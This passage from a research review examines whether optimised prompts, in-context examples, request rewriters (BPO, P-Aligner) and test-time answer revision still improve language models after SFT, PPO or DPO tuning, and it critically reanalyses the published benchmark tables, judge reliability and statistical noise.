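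However, changing a few tokens can change behaviour a lot. The log-odds between two responses are a sum over their tokens, so a single token can account for almost all of the effect of training. A refusal and a helpful answer may differ at the first word, after which the base model would continue either one much as the tuned model would. The test also gives the base model the tuned model's text up to the token being compared, so it doesn't show that the base model would have produced that text by itself.

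Style can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what tuning adds and gives only that part to a base model. Most of the tokens that changed help organise an answer, such as an opening "To find", but the more orderly, step-by-step answers were correct more often. A prompt that asks for numbered steps could therefore improve a base model's accuracy but do nothing for a tuned model that already works step by step.

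### Whether in-context examples are enough

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers to a request and a follow-up out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs that they compared. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

| Model | First turn: base with URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: base with URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
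|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first turn only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both from the original URIAL study. Most of the other tuned models scored at least a point higher than URIAL on that turn, and their lead was much larger on the follow-up question.

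Part of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings, the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. URIAL's settings always take the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn. The full URIAL prompt raised this to 6.99. The tuned version scored about the same under all the settings Zhao and colleagues tried, so one benefit of tuning seems to be consistent performance across decoding settings.

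They also tested whether the examples convey only a style. On Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced each sample answer with the answer to a different question of the same type, which kept the style suitable but made the content wrong. The score fell from 6.95 to 6.26, almost the same as with no examples (6.25). With answers to a different type of question, it fell to 3.73. A suitable style was therefore not enough to produce a gain here, and the sample answers also had to fit their questions.

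The fairest comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who used the same examples either in the prompt or as SFT data. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples. Beyond that, scores kept rising only with SFT. SFT also improved answers to follow-up questions, even though the examples had no follow-ups, while putting the examples in the prompt made those answers worse than using no examples. Adding follow-ups to the examples partly fixed this. Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned version.

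These results are strong evidence that a few examples can't replace tuning. But the benefit of adding an optimised prompt to a tuned model depends on whether the prompt can contribute something that training left out.

### Later work on what tuning changes

Recent studies give some reason to think that a prompt can still add something after training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it when the program can use the model. In mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, pre-training made strong scores possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough.

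A kilobyte of plain English is about 170 words, the length of an ordinary system prompt. These programs need not be prompts, and a short prompt that works may be hard to find. But if so little information can produce strong performance, tuning may make a model easier to steer with a few words. Prompt optimisation could then improve a tuned model more than the overlap argument suggests.

*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training changes more than the format of a model's answers. It also altered weights in the early layers, how the model draws on a text when processing a question about it, and the quality of the model's judgements. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the point of answering than before post-training, although the representation of the text itself was preserved. A better-worded question might recover some of the information that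 the tuned model no longer uses, in which case the prompt would be making up for damage done by training. This is still a conjecture, because the study did not search for prompts that reverse these changes.

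## Optimised system prompts and examples on chat models

In theory, a better prompt can still improve a tuned model. Singla and colleagues tested how much it helps on everyday requests. Their method, dynamic rewarding with prompt optimisation (DRPO), rewrites a set of in-context examples and then searches for a system prompt to go with them. They applied it to three base models, their tuned versions, and gpt-3.5-turbo.

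### Grading by criteria that fit the request

DRPO uses GPT-4 Turbo to grade each answer by two to five criteria that matter for the request. GPT-4 Turbo can take these from a list of 14, which includes helpfulness, factuality, conciseness and empathy, or invent new ones. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gives a reason for each score, and the average score is used as the reward.

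In an example from Singla and colleagues, a user asks for average December temperatures by US state, and the model lists figures. GPT-4 Turbo scores the answer 5 for helpfulness and 4 for factuality, but only 2 for "limitations", because the answer doesn't acknowledge the limits of the data. The reward is the average of the three scores, (5 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 3.67. The next system prompt states that the model has no access to real-time data and should indicate when an answer rests on general knowledge. Without the limitations score, the average would have been 4.5, and GPT-4 Turbo would have had little to fix.

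### Examples first, then the system prompt

DRPO starts with 16 requests, each paired with a draft answer. Three pairs come from URIAL, the hand-written prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other 13. Half of the requests are for information and half are for something unethical, so the examples also show the model how to refuse.

GPT-4 Turbo scores and criticises each draft answer, then rewrites it in response, for five rounds. It writes one new version per round and always continues from the newest, even if it is worse than the one before, so this stage involves no real search.

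The system prompt does have to compete with alternatives. The search begins with "You are a helpful assistant" and repeats these steps for 20 rounds:

1. Take one sample request and find the two optimised examples that resemble it most.
2. Let the model under study answer the request, with the current system prompt and those examples in place.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo score and criticise the answer, then write three new versions of the system prompt.
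4. Keep the two best prompts for the next round.

The best prompt at the end becomes that model's system prompt. The model receives it before every request, together with the two examples most similar to that request.

The search makes 380 calls, 260 to GPT-4 Turbo and 120 to the model under study. DRPO stores the chosen criteria, so the search needs only 360 calls for each further model. Rewriting the examples takes another 16 × (1 + 5 + 5) = 176 calls, but only once, because every model uses the same set. These are few calls by the standards of alignment research. By comparison, answering and grading the 800 helpfulness questions in the final test takes about 1,600 calls for each combination of model and prompt.

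### What the search wrote for gpt-3.5-turbo

The optimised system prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo is about 200 words long. It instructs the model to give accurate, engaging and "emotionally resonant" answers, acknowledge gaps in its knowledge, and avoid overwhelming the user with information.

Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that the search identified the model's particular weaknesses, including the limits of its knowledge. But they had already told GPT-4 Turbo to mention limitations, such as having no internet access and being unable to take physical actions. The final prompt's sentence about real-time data therefore doesn't show that the search discovered a weakness in gpt-3.5-turbo.

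According to another sentence, it is essential to "delve into authorial intent, historical contexts, and cultural significance". This advice doesn't suit a request about the weather. It probably came from a sample question about a book, since each round used only one request. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to write a general prompt that did not depend on the current request, but the advice still reached the final version.

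### Results on base and tuned models

The final test used just-eval-instruct, a benchmark that combines requests from five alignment datasets. GPT-4 Turbo rated answers to 800 of these requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The table shows the average of the five ratings and how much of the gap to a perfect 5 DRPO closed.

| Model | Plain prompt | URIAL | DRPO | DRPO's gain over plain | Share of distance to 5 |
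|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | +1.96 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 | +0.40 | 30% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | +2.21 | 74% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 | +0.29 | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | +2.05 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 | +0.33 | 35% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 | +0.41 | 48% |
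| GPT-4 | 4.24 | not tested | not tested | | |

DRPO improved all four tuned models on all five qualities, as scored by GPT-4 Turbo. This is evidence that prompt optimisation adds to the gains from tuning. URIAL also raised every tuned model's average score, but only by 0.07 to 0.19.

In the three pairs, the tuned model gained only 13% to 20% as much as its base version. This is partly because tuned models start closer to the maximum score, but they also closed a smaller share of the gap to it. If we convert each score's position on the 1-to-5 scale to log-odds, the tuned models' gains are still only 19% to 24% of the base models'.

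Much of this difference comes from how badly base models respond to a plain prompt. For Llama 2 70B, the difference nearly disappears when the starting point is URIAL instead of a plain prompt. An apparent error in the published results prevents the same check on the other two pairs.

The URIAL scores for Mistral 7B Instruct and the base version of Llama 3 8B are identical on all five qualities: 3.94, 4.51, 3.69, 2.99 and 3.75. Two models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places five times, so someone probably copied one row over the other. Both the conference paper and the preprint by Singla and colleagues contain the duplicate. We can't tell which model the scores belong to, and each of the two pairs uses one of the rows. The error doesn't affect the comparison between DRPO and the plain prompt, but it makes URIAL's gain of 0.12 on Mistral 7B Instruct unreliable.

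The results also partly contradict the abstract, which reports that base models with DRPO outperform their tuned counterparts. This is true of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, but the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 3.88 with DRPO, below the 4.07 that its tuned version reached with a plain prompt. When both versions had DRPO, the tuned one led by 0.52, compared with 0.13 for Llama 2 and no lead for Mistral. Llama 3 therefore scored higher with both tuning and DRPO than with either alone.

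Of the four tuned models that received DRPO, gpt-3.5-turbo had the highest initial score and gained the most, so this small group shows no sign that better models benefit less. Singla and colleagues expect models that follow instructions better to have more potential to improve through prompting. GPT-4 would have been a good test of this, but they ran it only with the plain prompt.

### Mostly deeper and livelier answers

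The averages hide which qualities improved. On tuned models, DRPO's gains over the plain prompt were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Share from depth and engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.71 | +0.73 | 72% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.61 | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.63 | +0.64 | 77% |
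| gpt-3.5-turbo | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.77 | +1.03 | 87% |

If the gains were spread evenly, depth and engagement would account for 40% of the total. They accounted for 41% to 42% on the base models, so the prompt improved everything about equally there, but they made up most of the gain on the tuned models.

Tuned models had more room to improve on depth and engagement because their answers were already clear and helpful. This only partly explains the larger gains on those two qualities, since Llama 2 70B Chat gained only 0.15 on factuality despite being more than a full point below the maximum. Excluding depth and engagement reduces the tuned models' average gains from 0.29–0.41 to 0.09–0.19.

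This also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct with DRPO scored 4.40, ahead of GPT-4's 4.24 with the plain prompt. GPT-4's answers were more helpful, clearer and more factual, with 4.52 for factuality against 4.16. The smaller model scored higher overall only because its answers scored much higher on depth and engagement. Most people who needed correct information would still choose GPT-4.

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied how the style of an in-context example affects the same ratings. They took 20 informative examples, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in several styles, and measured how much each example changed an untuned model's scores. In their original style, the examples raised depth by 0.19 on average and lowered engagement by 0.56. Longer versions raised depth by 0.42. Versions with a more human tone raised engagement by 0.75. Versions that combined greater length, a human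 tone and a three-part structure raised depth by 0.74 and engagement by 1.32.

These examples shared the same questions and most of their content, so style alone can produce large changes in the two qualities that improved most under DRPO. But the experiment used untuned models, so it only suggests what might be happening in tuned ones.

Longer answers may account for a large part of the improvement. When three examples in the combined style replaced URIAL, the average answer from the base version of Mistral 7B grew from 215 to 305 words, and its depth score rose from 3.90 to 4.42. Hua and colleagues argue that their method improves quality without making answers longer, but they base this on comparisons that include their other example sets. The set with the highest depth scores produced longer answers than URIAL on all three models they tested.

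The published DRPO results don't include answer lengths. The optimised prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo warns against excessive information, and conciseness is one of the criteria GPT-4 Turbo can choose, so the search didn't simply favour longer answers. But Singla and colleagues didn't test a one-sentence request for more detail, which might have produced some of the same gain in depth without a search.

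URIAL raised gpt-3.5-turbo's engagement score by 0.56 but lowered its helpfulness score by 0.26 and its clarity score by 0.12. DRPO raised engagement further without reducing helpfulness or clarity.

### Whether the examples or the system prompt did the work

Singla and colleagues also tested the two parts of the optimised prompt separately. To test the examples, they paired them with a basic system prompt.

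| Model | Plain prompt | Optimised system prompt only | Optimised examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.66 | 3.67 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.14 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 4.55 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.63 | 4.17 | 4.23 |

On Mistral 7B Instruct, the examples produced nearly all of the gain. The system prompt added 0.01 when used alone and 0.02 on top of the examples, both small enough to be noise. On gpt-3.5-turbo, the system prompt alone added 0.20 and the examples alone added 0.28. Together they added 0.41, close to the 0.48 sum of their separate gains, so they seem to have improved partly different things.

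One possible reason is that gpt-3.5-turbo was better at following a long list of instructions, while the smaller Mistral model needed to see a finished answer. Two models are too few to be sure.

DRPO rewrites its examples once for all models and uses the 380-call search only for the system prompt. A developer using Mistral 7B Instruct could therefore keep the rewritten examples, skip the search and lose almost nothing. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the search added another 0.13 to the score.

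It is less clear how much rewriting the examples contributed, because no tuned model was tested with the 16 original drafts. URIAL is the closest thing to a control, but its examples differ in number and content, and its score on Mistral 7B Instruct is one of the doubtful ones.

A separate test by Singla and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They made GPT-4 Turbo use the same six criteria for every request (the benchmark's five plus safety). Mistral 7B Instruct's score fell from 4.06 to 3.86 when they did this only while rewriting the examples, and to 4.02 when they did it only during the system prompt search. The way GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the examples therefore had a noticeable effect on the score, and a larger one than the way it searched for the system prompt.

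Adding more examples did not reliably help either. Mistral 7B Instruct did best with two, and further examples made every request longer.

### Using a prompt on a different model

A developer who changes models may want to keep the old system prompt. Singla and colleagues tested reusing a prompt this way only on base models, and the scores were close. With the optimised examples in place, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.06 with its own system prompt, 4.03 with the one for Llama 2 70B and 4.04 with the basic prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The borrowed prompt was no better than the basic one on Mistral 7B, and a borrowed prompt was barely better on Llama 2 70B.

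The examples transferred much better. Both base models in this test scored above 4 with the shared examples and a basic system prompt, and so did Mistral 7B Instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo. For a team that switches models often, a good set of examples is probably a safer choice than a system prompt written for one model. But the study did not test whether a system prompt from one tuned model works on another, which is the case that matters most to such a team.

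### Whether DRPO is compatible with training

Singla and colleagues conclude that DRPO is compatible with alignment by training because it further improves tuned models. Their results support this only for helpfulness as scored by one judge model, which was closely related to the model that wrote the prompts and examples. That relationship may have inflated the gains.

They left out the near-perfect safety scores, which may be reasonable for these prompts, but models don't always score that well on this benchmark. When Hua and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 7B only informative examples, it scored 2.81 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.42 with URIAL. A tuned model would probably be less sensitive to the choice of examples. Still, a compatibility claim should include safety scores, because a prompt that made answers livelier but refusals less reliable would not be compatible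 with the purpose of the training.

The tuned models date from 2023 and 2024. A newer model that already writes detailed, conversational answers might gain little from a prompt that asks for them.

### A newer test without examples

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) used a different method on a somewhat newer tuned model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The method starts with 20 pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. A language model reads the pairs and writes rules that would explain the choices. A program merges similar rules and checks them on other pairs, and a language model then turns the best ones into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words, with no in-context examples.

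They compared this prompt with the plain model and with the same model further trained with DPO on about 1,000 preference pairs. The judge, GLM-5.1, was from a different model family than the answering model and the models that wrote the rules. It judged each pair of answers three times, in varying order, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows win rates excluding ties, on about 100 requests per dataset.

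| Preference data | Prompt against plain model | DPO against plain model | Prompt against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy responses | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Secure code | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Correct code | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Admitting uncertainty about facts | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |

Qwen had already been through SFT and preference training, so comparing it with and without the prompt tests whether prompt optimisation still helps after both. The prompted model won 70% of the time on average, a win-rate difference of 40 points. Controlling for length changed individual results by six points at most. The independent judge and the check on length make this better evidence than DRPO's in those respects.

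The judge gave a usable verdict on only about 30% of the therapy pairs, so the highest figure is also one of the least certain. The test of factual uncertainty had only 44 requests. Krishnan and colleagues checked the judge against the labels in three of the datasets and found 60% to 70% agreement. They did not use human raters.

The comparison with DPO is harder to believe. The prompt and DPO beat the plain model about equally often, 70% and 71% of the time on average, so a direct comparison between them should be close, but the prompt won 75% of the time. Krishnan and colleagues report that the judge's preferences were circular for 13% to 25% of requests, depending on the dataset, meaning it preferred the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. They also did not give the prompt to the DPO-trained model, so the study doesn't show whether the prompt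 would improve it further.

General helpfulness is the dataset most like the benchmark used for DRPO, and the prompt hardly helped there. It won 55% of 100 requests, which is within the range that chance would produce. The model had room to improve, since DPO won 70% on the same kind of request. Krishnan and colleagues think that preferences about general helpfulness are too varied to fit into a short list of rules, unlike a preference for secure code.

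DRPO's gains on general requests don't necessarily contradict this, because they came largely from in-context examples, which this method doesn't use. DRPO also selects examples that resemble each request, so it doesn't need one set of rules to cover every request. DRPO's system prompt alone was just as ineffective on Mistral 7B Instruct. The gain of 0.20 from the system prompt on gpt-3.5-turbo fits this explanation less well, though the difference in judges could account for it.

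Krishnan and colleagues also indicate how much results vary from one search to the next, which the DRPO study does not. They repeated the procedure with 10 to 50 preference pairs and compared each resulting prompt with DPO, this time with a Gemma model as the judge. On technical questions, the prompts' win rate stayed between 64% and 70%. On factual uncertainty, it was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40, so a single search on that dataset could have favoured either method by a wide margin. Most of this variation probably comes from which pairs the search happened to use and which rules it wrote, because more data should not make a prompt that much worse.

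## Rewriting each request for models trained with PPO or DPO

A single system prompt has to suit every request, which is probably why a short list of rules did so little for general helpfulness. BPO avoids this by rewriting each request individually. Cheng and colleagues also tried it on models they had trained themselves with PPO and DPO, so they could measure directly whether a better prompt still helps after preference training.

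### How BPO learns to rewrite

BPO learns from preference pairs, the same kind of data as RLHF.

1. Collect: Cheng and colleagues sampled 15,000 requests from four public datasets and kept 14,395 after filtering. People supplied the preferences in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 in the fourth.
2. Compare: ChatGPT reads the request and both responses, and explains what makes the preferred one better.
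3. Rewrite: ChatGPT improves the request so that it would lead to answers like the preferred one. Its instructions tell it to keep all the original information and not to copy detailed constraints from the good response.
4. Train: the pairs of original and improved requests become training data for a rewriter, which starts as Llama 2 7B Chat.

The finished rewriter needs only the user's request as input. For example, it turns "Tell Me About Harry Potter" into a request for a detailed overview of the franchise that covers its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. The rewritten request gives the answering model a description of a good answer, which the user had not spelled out.

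Cheng and colleagues read 500 rewrites and found four common kinds of change:

- Asking for an explanation: the sum (6+2)*(2-2) gains a request for step-by-step working.
- Elaborating: the rewriter clarifies requests that are too brief or contain errors, such as "Identify all the countries South America".
- Giving hints: a question about the differences between Linux and OpenBSD gains a list of points to compare, including security and licences.
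- Making the request safer: "How to hot wire a car" becomes a question about car security.

The last of these answers a different question from the one the user asked, so it works much like a refusal.

Some rewrites are mistakes. One turned a request for a short essay on the Second World War into a request for a detailed one, and another dropped the passage about dolphins that the user wanted facts from. When a user asks for a summary, the rewriter may also alter the text to be summarised. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long requests in the training data.

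### BPO on top of PPO and DPO

The main test used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, which had already had SFT. Cheng and colleagues trained copies of each size with PPO or DPO, then compared their answers with and without BPO. The PPO requests came from the same four datasets as BPO's training data, so PPO and BPO learned from similar preferences and we might expect their gains to overlap.

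The table gives win-rate differences over the original Vicuna, with GPT-4 and then Claude as the judge.

| | 7B, GPT-4 | 7B, Claude | 13B, GPT-4 | 13B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | +18.5 | +14.4 | +13.1 | +12.8 |
| PPO | +7.0 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +7.6 |
| PPO and BPO | +15.2 | +11.4 | +17.0 | +18.7 |
| DPO | +20.4 | +10.8 | +18.1 | +9.4 |
| DPO and BPO | +29.1 | +22.2 | +32.9 | +20.4 |

The head-to-head comparisons with and without BPO measure stacking directly:

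| BPO's gain on | 7B, GPT-4 | 7B, Claude | 13B, GPT-4 | 13B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Vicuna | +18.5 | +14.4 | +13.1 | +12.8 |
| Vicuna with PPO | +14.8 | +6.7 | +12.3 | +7.8 |
| Vicuna with DPO | +12.8 | +10.6 | +11.2 | +14.0 |

BPO improved the PPO and DPO models in all eight comparisons. Both judges agreed on the direction, so this is good evidence of stacking.

The claim that BPO outperforms training is weaker. GPT-4 preferred BPO alone to PPO alone by 13.8 points on the 7B model and 7.9 on the 13B model, but it put BPO and DPO almost level, with differences of 0.2 and 0.9. The PPO models may also have been weak opponents. They had one pass of training with standard software, and PPO's gain of 7.0 on the 7B model is small enough to be chance. (The published shares of wins, ties and losses behind that figure don't add up to 100% on two of the four test sets, so it could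 also be off by about a point.)

### Whether the gains are "orthogonal"

Cheng and colleagues call BPO "orthogonal" to RLHF. If this means that the two gains are independent, they should add up. With GPT-4 as the judge, they mostly fall short:

| | Simple sum | Sum in log-odds | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO and BPO | 25.5 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| 7B, DPO and BPO | 38.9 | 37.5 | 29.1 |
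| 13B, PPO and BPO | 21.8 | 21.6 | 17.0 |
| 13B, DPO and BPO | 31.2 | 30.5 | 32.9 |

On the 7B model, PPO and BPO together scored 15.2, below the 18.5 that BPO scored without PPO. DPO and BPO together scored about 9 points less than the sum of their separate scores on the 7B model, and roughly matched that sum on the 13B model.

The scale's limit of 100 points could explain part of the shortfall. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula as in RLHF's reward models. Its quality gap between two systems is the log-odds of the first one winning, and these gaps do add. If we count a tie as half a win and write the two win-rate differences as fractions d₁ and d₂, the combined difference should be

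d = (d₁ + d₂) / (1 + d₁d₂)

For BPO and DPO on the 7B model, this is (0.185 + 0.204) / (1 + 0.185 × 0.204) = 0.375, or 37.5 points. That is only 1.4 points less than the simple sum of the two gains, so the limit of the scale explains little of the shortfall.

More importantly, a verdict records which answer is better, but not by how much. If BPO's answer to a request already beats the original, DPO can improve it further without adding a win. So even if BPO and DPO improve quality independently, their combined gain in wins can be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

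Judges are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes preferred model A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened on about 4% of requests when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on about 8% when they were similar, as different versions of Vicuna presumably are. The models' overall win rates contained no such cycles when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, but contained some when it saw each pair in only one random order, as in Cheng and colleagues' procedure.

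### How much noise 732 requests leave

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an average score as √(Var(s) / n), where s is the score on one question and n is the number of questions. Here, s is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

Cheng and colleagues' overall figures are unweighted averages of the results on four test sets with 80, 252, 200 and 200 requests, so each request in the smallest set counts about three times as much as one in the largest. The 95% margin of error with this weighting is about 7.5 points either way, assuming about as many ties as GPT-4 gave. Claude gave no ties, which widens the margin to about 8 points.

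All four of GPT-4's stacking gains are above the range of chance, but Claude's two figures for PPO, 6.7 and 7.8, are just within it.

The smallest test set, which consists of open-ended questions, also raises the averages. On the 7B model with DPO, BPO gained 30.1 points on that set but only 6.0 to 9.1 on the other three. Weighting every request equally, rather than every test set, reduces this model's average gain from 12.8 to 9.7 points. The average gains in the other three comparisons also shrink, but none falls below 9 points.

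Overlap is much harder to measure. BPO's gain was smaller after preference training than before it in seven of the eight comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points according to GPT-4 and 3.8 according to Claude. But each of these differences has a margin of error of about 11 points if the errors are independent. Miller shows that the margin is narrower if the same requests tend to produce high scores in both comparisons. Cheng and colleagues did not publish the verdicts for individual requests in their paper, so we can't tell how much narrower. The results are consistent with the gains being "orthogonal", but also with PPO or DPO removing half of BPO's benefit.

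Generating more answers per request would make the comparison more precise. In an example with 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging over several answers to each problem lowers the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. A repeat of the Vicuna experiment could use the same 732 requests and generate several answers to each.

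### Commercial models of 2023

Most commercial models had much more preference training than these copies of Vicuna. BPO improved every one that Cheng and colleagues tried:

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
| text-bison (Google) | +20.5 | +14.3 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | +12.9 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude 2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |

The two strongest models gained the least, and each gained mainly on one test set. GPT-4 gained 28 points on the Dolly questions, a sample of requests written by people, but only 2 to 6 on the other three sets. Claude 2 showed almost the same pattern, with its largest gain on the 80 open-ended questions and gains of 2 and 3 points on two other sets. A customer who used BPO with GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have noticed a clear improvement on some kinds of request and none on others.

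BPO's method of rewriting seems to matter. When gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote requests for itself without learning from preferences, it gained only 4.6 points, compared with 22.0 with BPO. On one test set, its own rewrites made its answers clearly worse.

Cheng and colleagues also tried OPRO, an earlier method that searches for one prompt per type of task. After 200 steps, its prompts made answers worse in more than half of the task types. Its prompt for summarisation asked for the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", which makes no sense for most texts. BPO rewrites each request separately, so one bad rewrite can't affect a whole task.

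### Rewriting the same request five times

To test whether repeated rewriting helps more, Cheng and colleagues passed the 80 open-ended questions through the rewriter five times and had gpt-3.5-turbo answer each version. The win-rate difference over the original questions rose through the fourth round and fell slightly in the fifth.

One question was originally about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the third round, it had become a request for a detailed analysis covering the length of the war, the number of casualties and the Holocaust. The fourth round changed nothing, and the fifth added a request to consider the chain of events.

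With only 80 questions, neither the small decline nor the exact number of useful rounds is reliable. Much of the added text consists of requests for more material, so some of the improvement may come from a judge's preference for longer answers. The only safeguard was to instruct GPT-4 to ignore length.

### P-Aligner: searching for better rewrites

ChatGPT wrote each of BPO's training examples in one attempt, and nobody checked whether the new request really led to a better answer. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, added this check. They started with 10,000 requests and searched for improved versions of each one:

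1. GPT-4 rewrites the request according to one of ten principles, such as adding background information or using a more polite tone.
2. Llama 3.1 8B writes three answers to the new version.
3. A reward model scores the answers against the original request, so a rewrite gains nothing by changing the question to an easier one.
4. The search continues from promising versions, for up to 20 steps.

Song and colleagues paired the best and worst versions of each request and used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter rewriter on these preference pairs. Like BPO, P-Aligner does its heavy computation in advance. It rewrites a request in about 0.1 seconds, while running the search with GPT-4 for each new request takes 5.3 seconds and gives similar results.

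They tested both rewriters on BPO's four test sets. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each model won against GPT-4o:

| Answering model | Original request | BPO | P-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 4.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL | 14.4% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 2 with SimPO | 62.0% | 67.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5% | 22.5% | 57.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B is apparently the base version here, and SimPO is a simplified form of DPO. Both rewriters improved the two tuned models, so BPO's benefit was not limited to the models in the original study. We can't tell from the gains whether tuning reduces the benefit, because the tuned and untuned models are from different families.

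The gains from the two kinds of prompt overlap. URIAL, the fixed prompt with examples, raised Llama's win rate from 1.2% to 14.4% on the original requests, but only from 23.2% to 24.4% on requests P-Aligner had already rewritten.

The gain on GPT-4 Turbo is suspiciously large. Rewording the requests took it from losing most comparisons with GPT-4o to winning most of them, which probably reflects the judging as much as the answers. When the user asked who sang for Aerosmith, Gemma named Steven Tyler in one sentence. P-Aligner's version asked for information on the lead vocalist, and the answer also described Tyler's voice, stage presence and charisma. A judge may prefer the longer answer even though the user only wanted a name.

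Both rewriters helped less on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Song and colleagues suggest that these requests are already clear and specific. If so, the benefit of rewriting depends on how much the user left out and on how well the model was trained, and a developer whose users write careful requests would gain less from rewriting them.

Repeated rewriting did not reliably improve P-Aligner's results either. With Gemma, scores on two test sets stayed level over successive rounds, while scores on the other two fluctuated or fell. Song and colleagues think the search had already found nearly the best version, so one pass was enough.

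In *PAS*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) keep the user's words and add a supplement of about 30 words. This prevents the rewriter from deleting a passage that the user wanted to discuss, although the supplement can still misdirect the answer. They report an average improvement of 6.09 points over earlier automatic methods. Baichuan, the company where several of them worked, describes a 33-billion-parameter version alongside its work on training in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024). At least one developer has therefore treated request rewriting as an addition to preference training.

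### Test-time preference optimisation: revising the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, leave the request alone and improve the answer. Their method, TPO, repeats a short loop for every request:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the best answer with the worst and explains the difference.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
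4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores those too.

After two rounds, the user receives the highest-scoring of the 15 answers. TPO resembles prompt optimisation because it changes the text the model responds to and keeps the weights fixed. But the text applies to only one request, and the system needs a reward model every time it answers.

Li and colleagues tested TPO on two 70-billion-parameter models built on the same Llama 3.1 base model. The one they call "unaligned" had SFT but no preference training, and the other, Meta's Instruct version, had both.

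| Benchmark | SFT only | SFT only, with TPO | Instruct | Instruct, with TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8 | 40.5 | 34.9 | 48.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.8 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 44.1 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 61.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 71.6 |

TPO improved the Instruct model on all four measures, but the gains were only about 40% to 60% as large as the SFT model's. After TPO, the two models scored almost the same on Arena-Hard and MATH-500, so it seems to have made up for most of the advantage the Instruct model started with.

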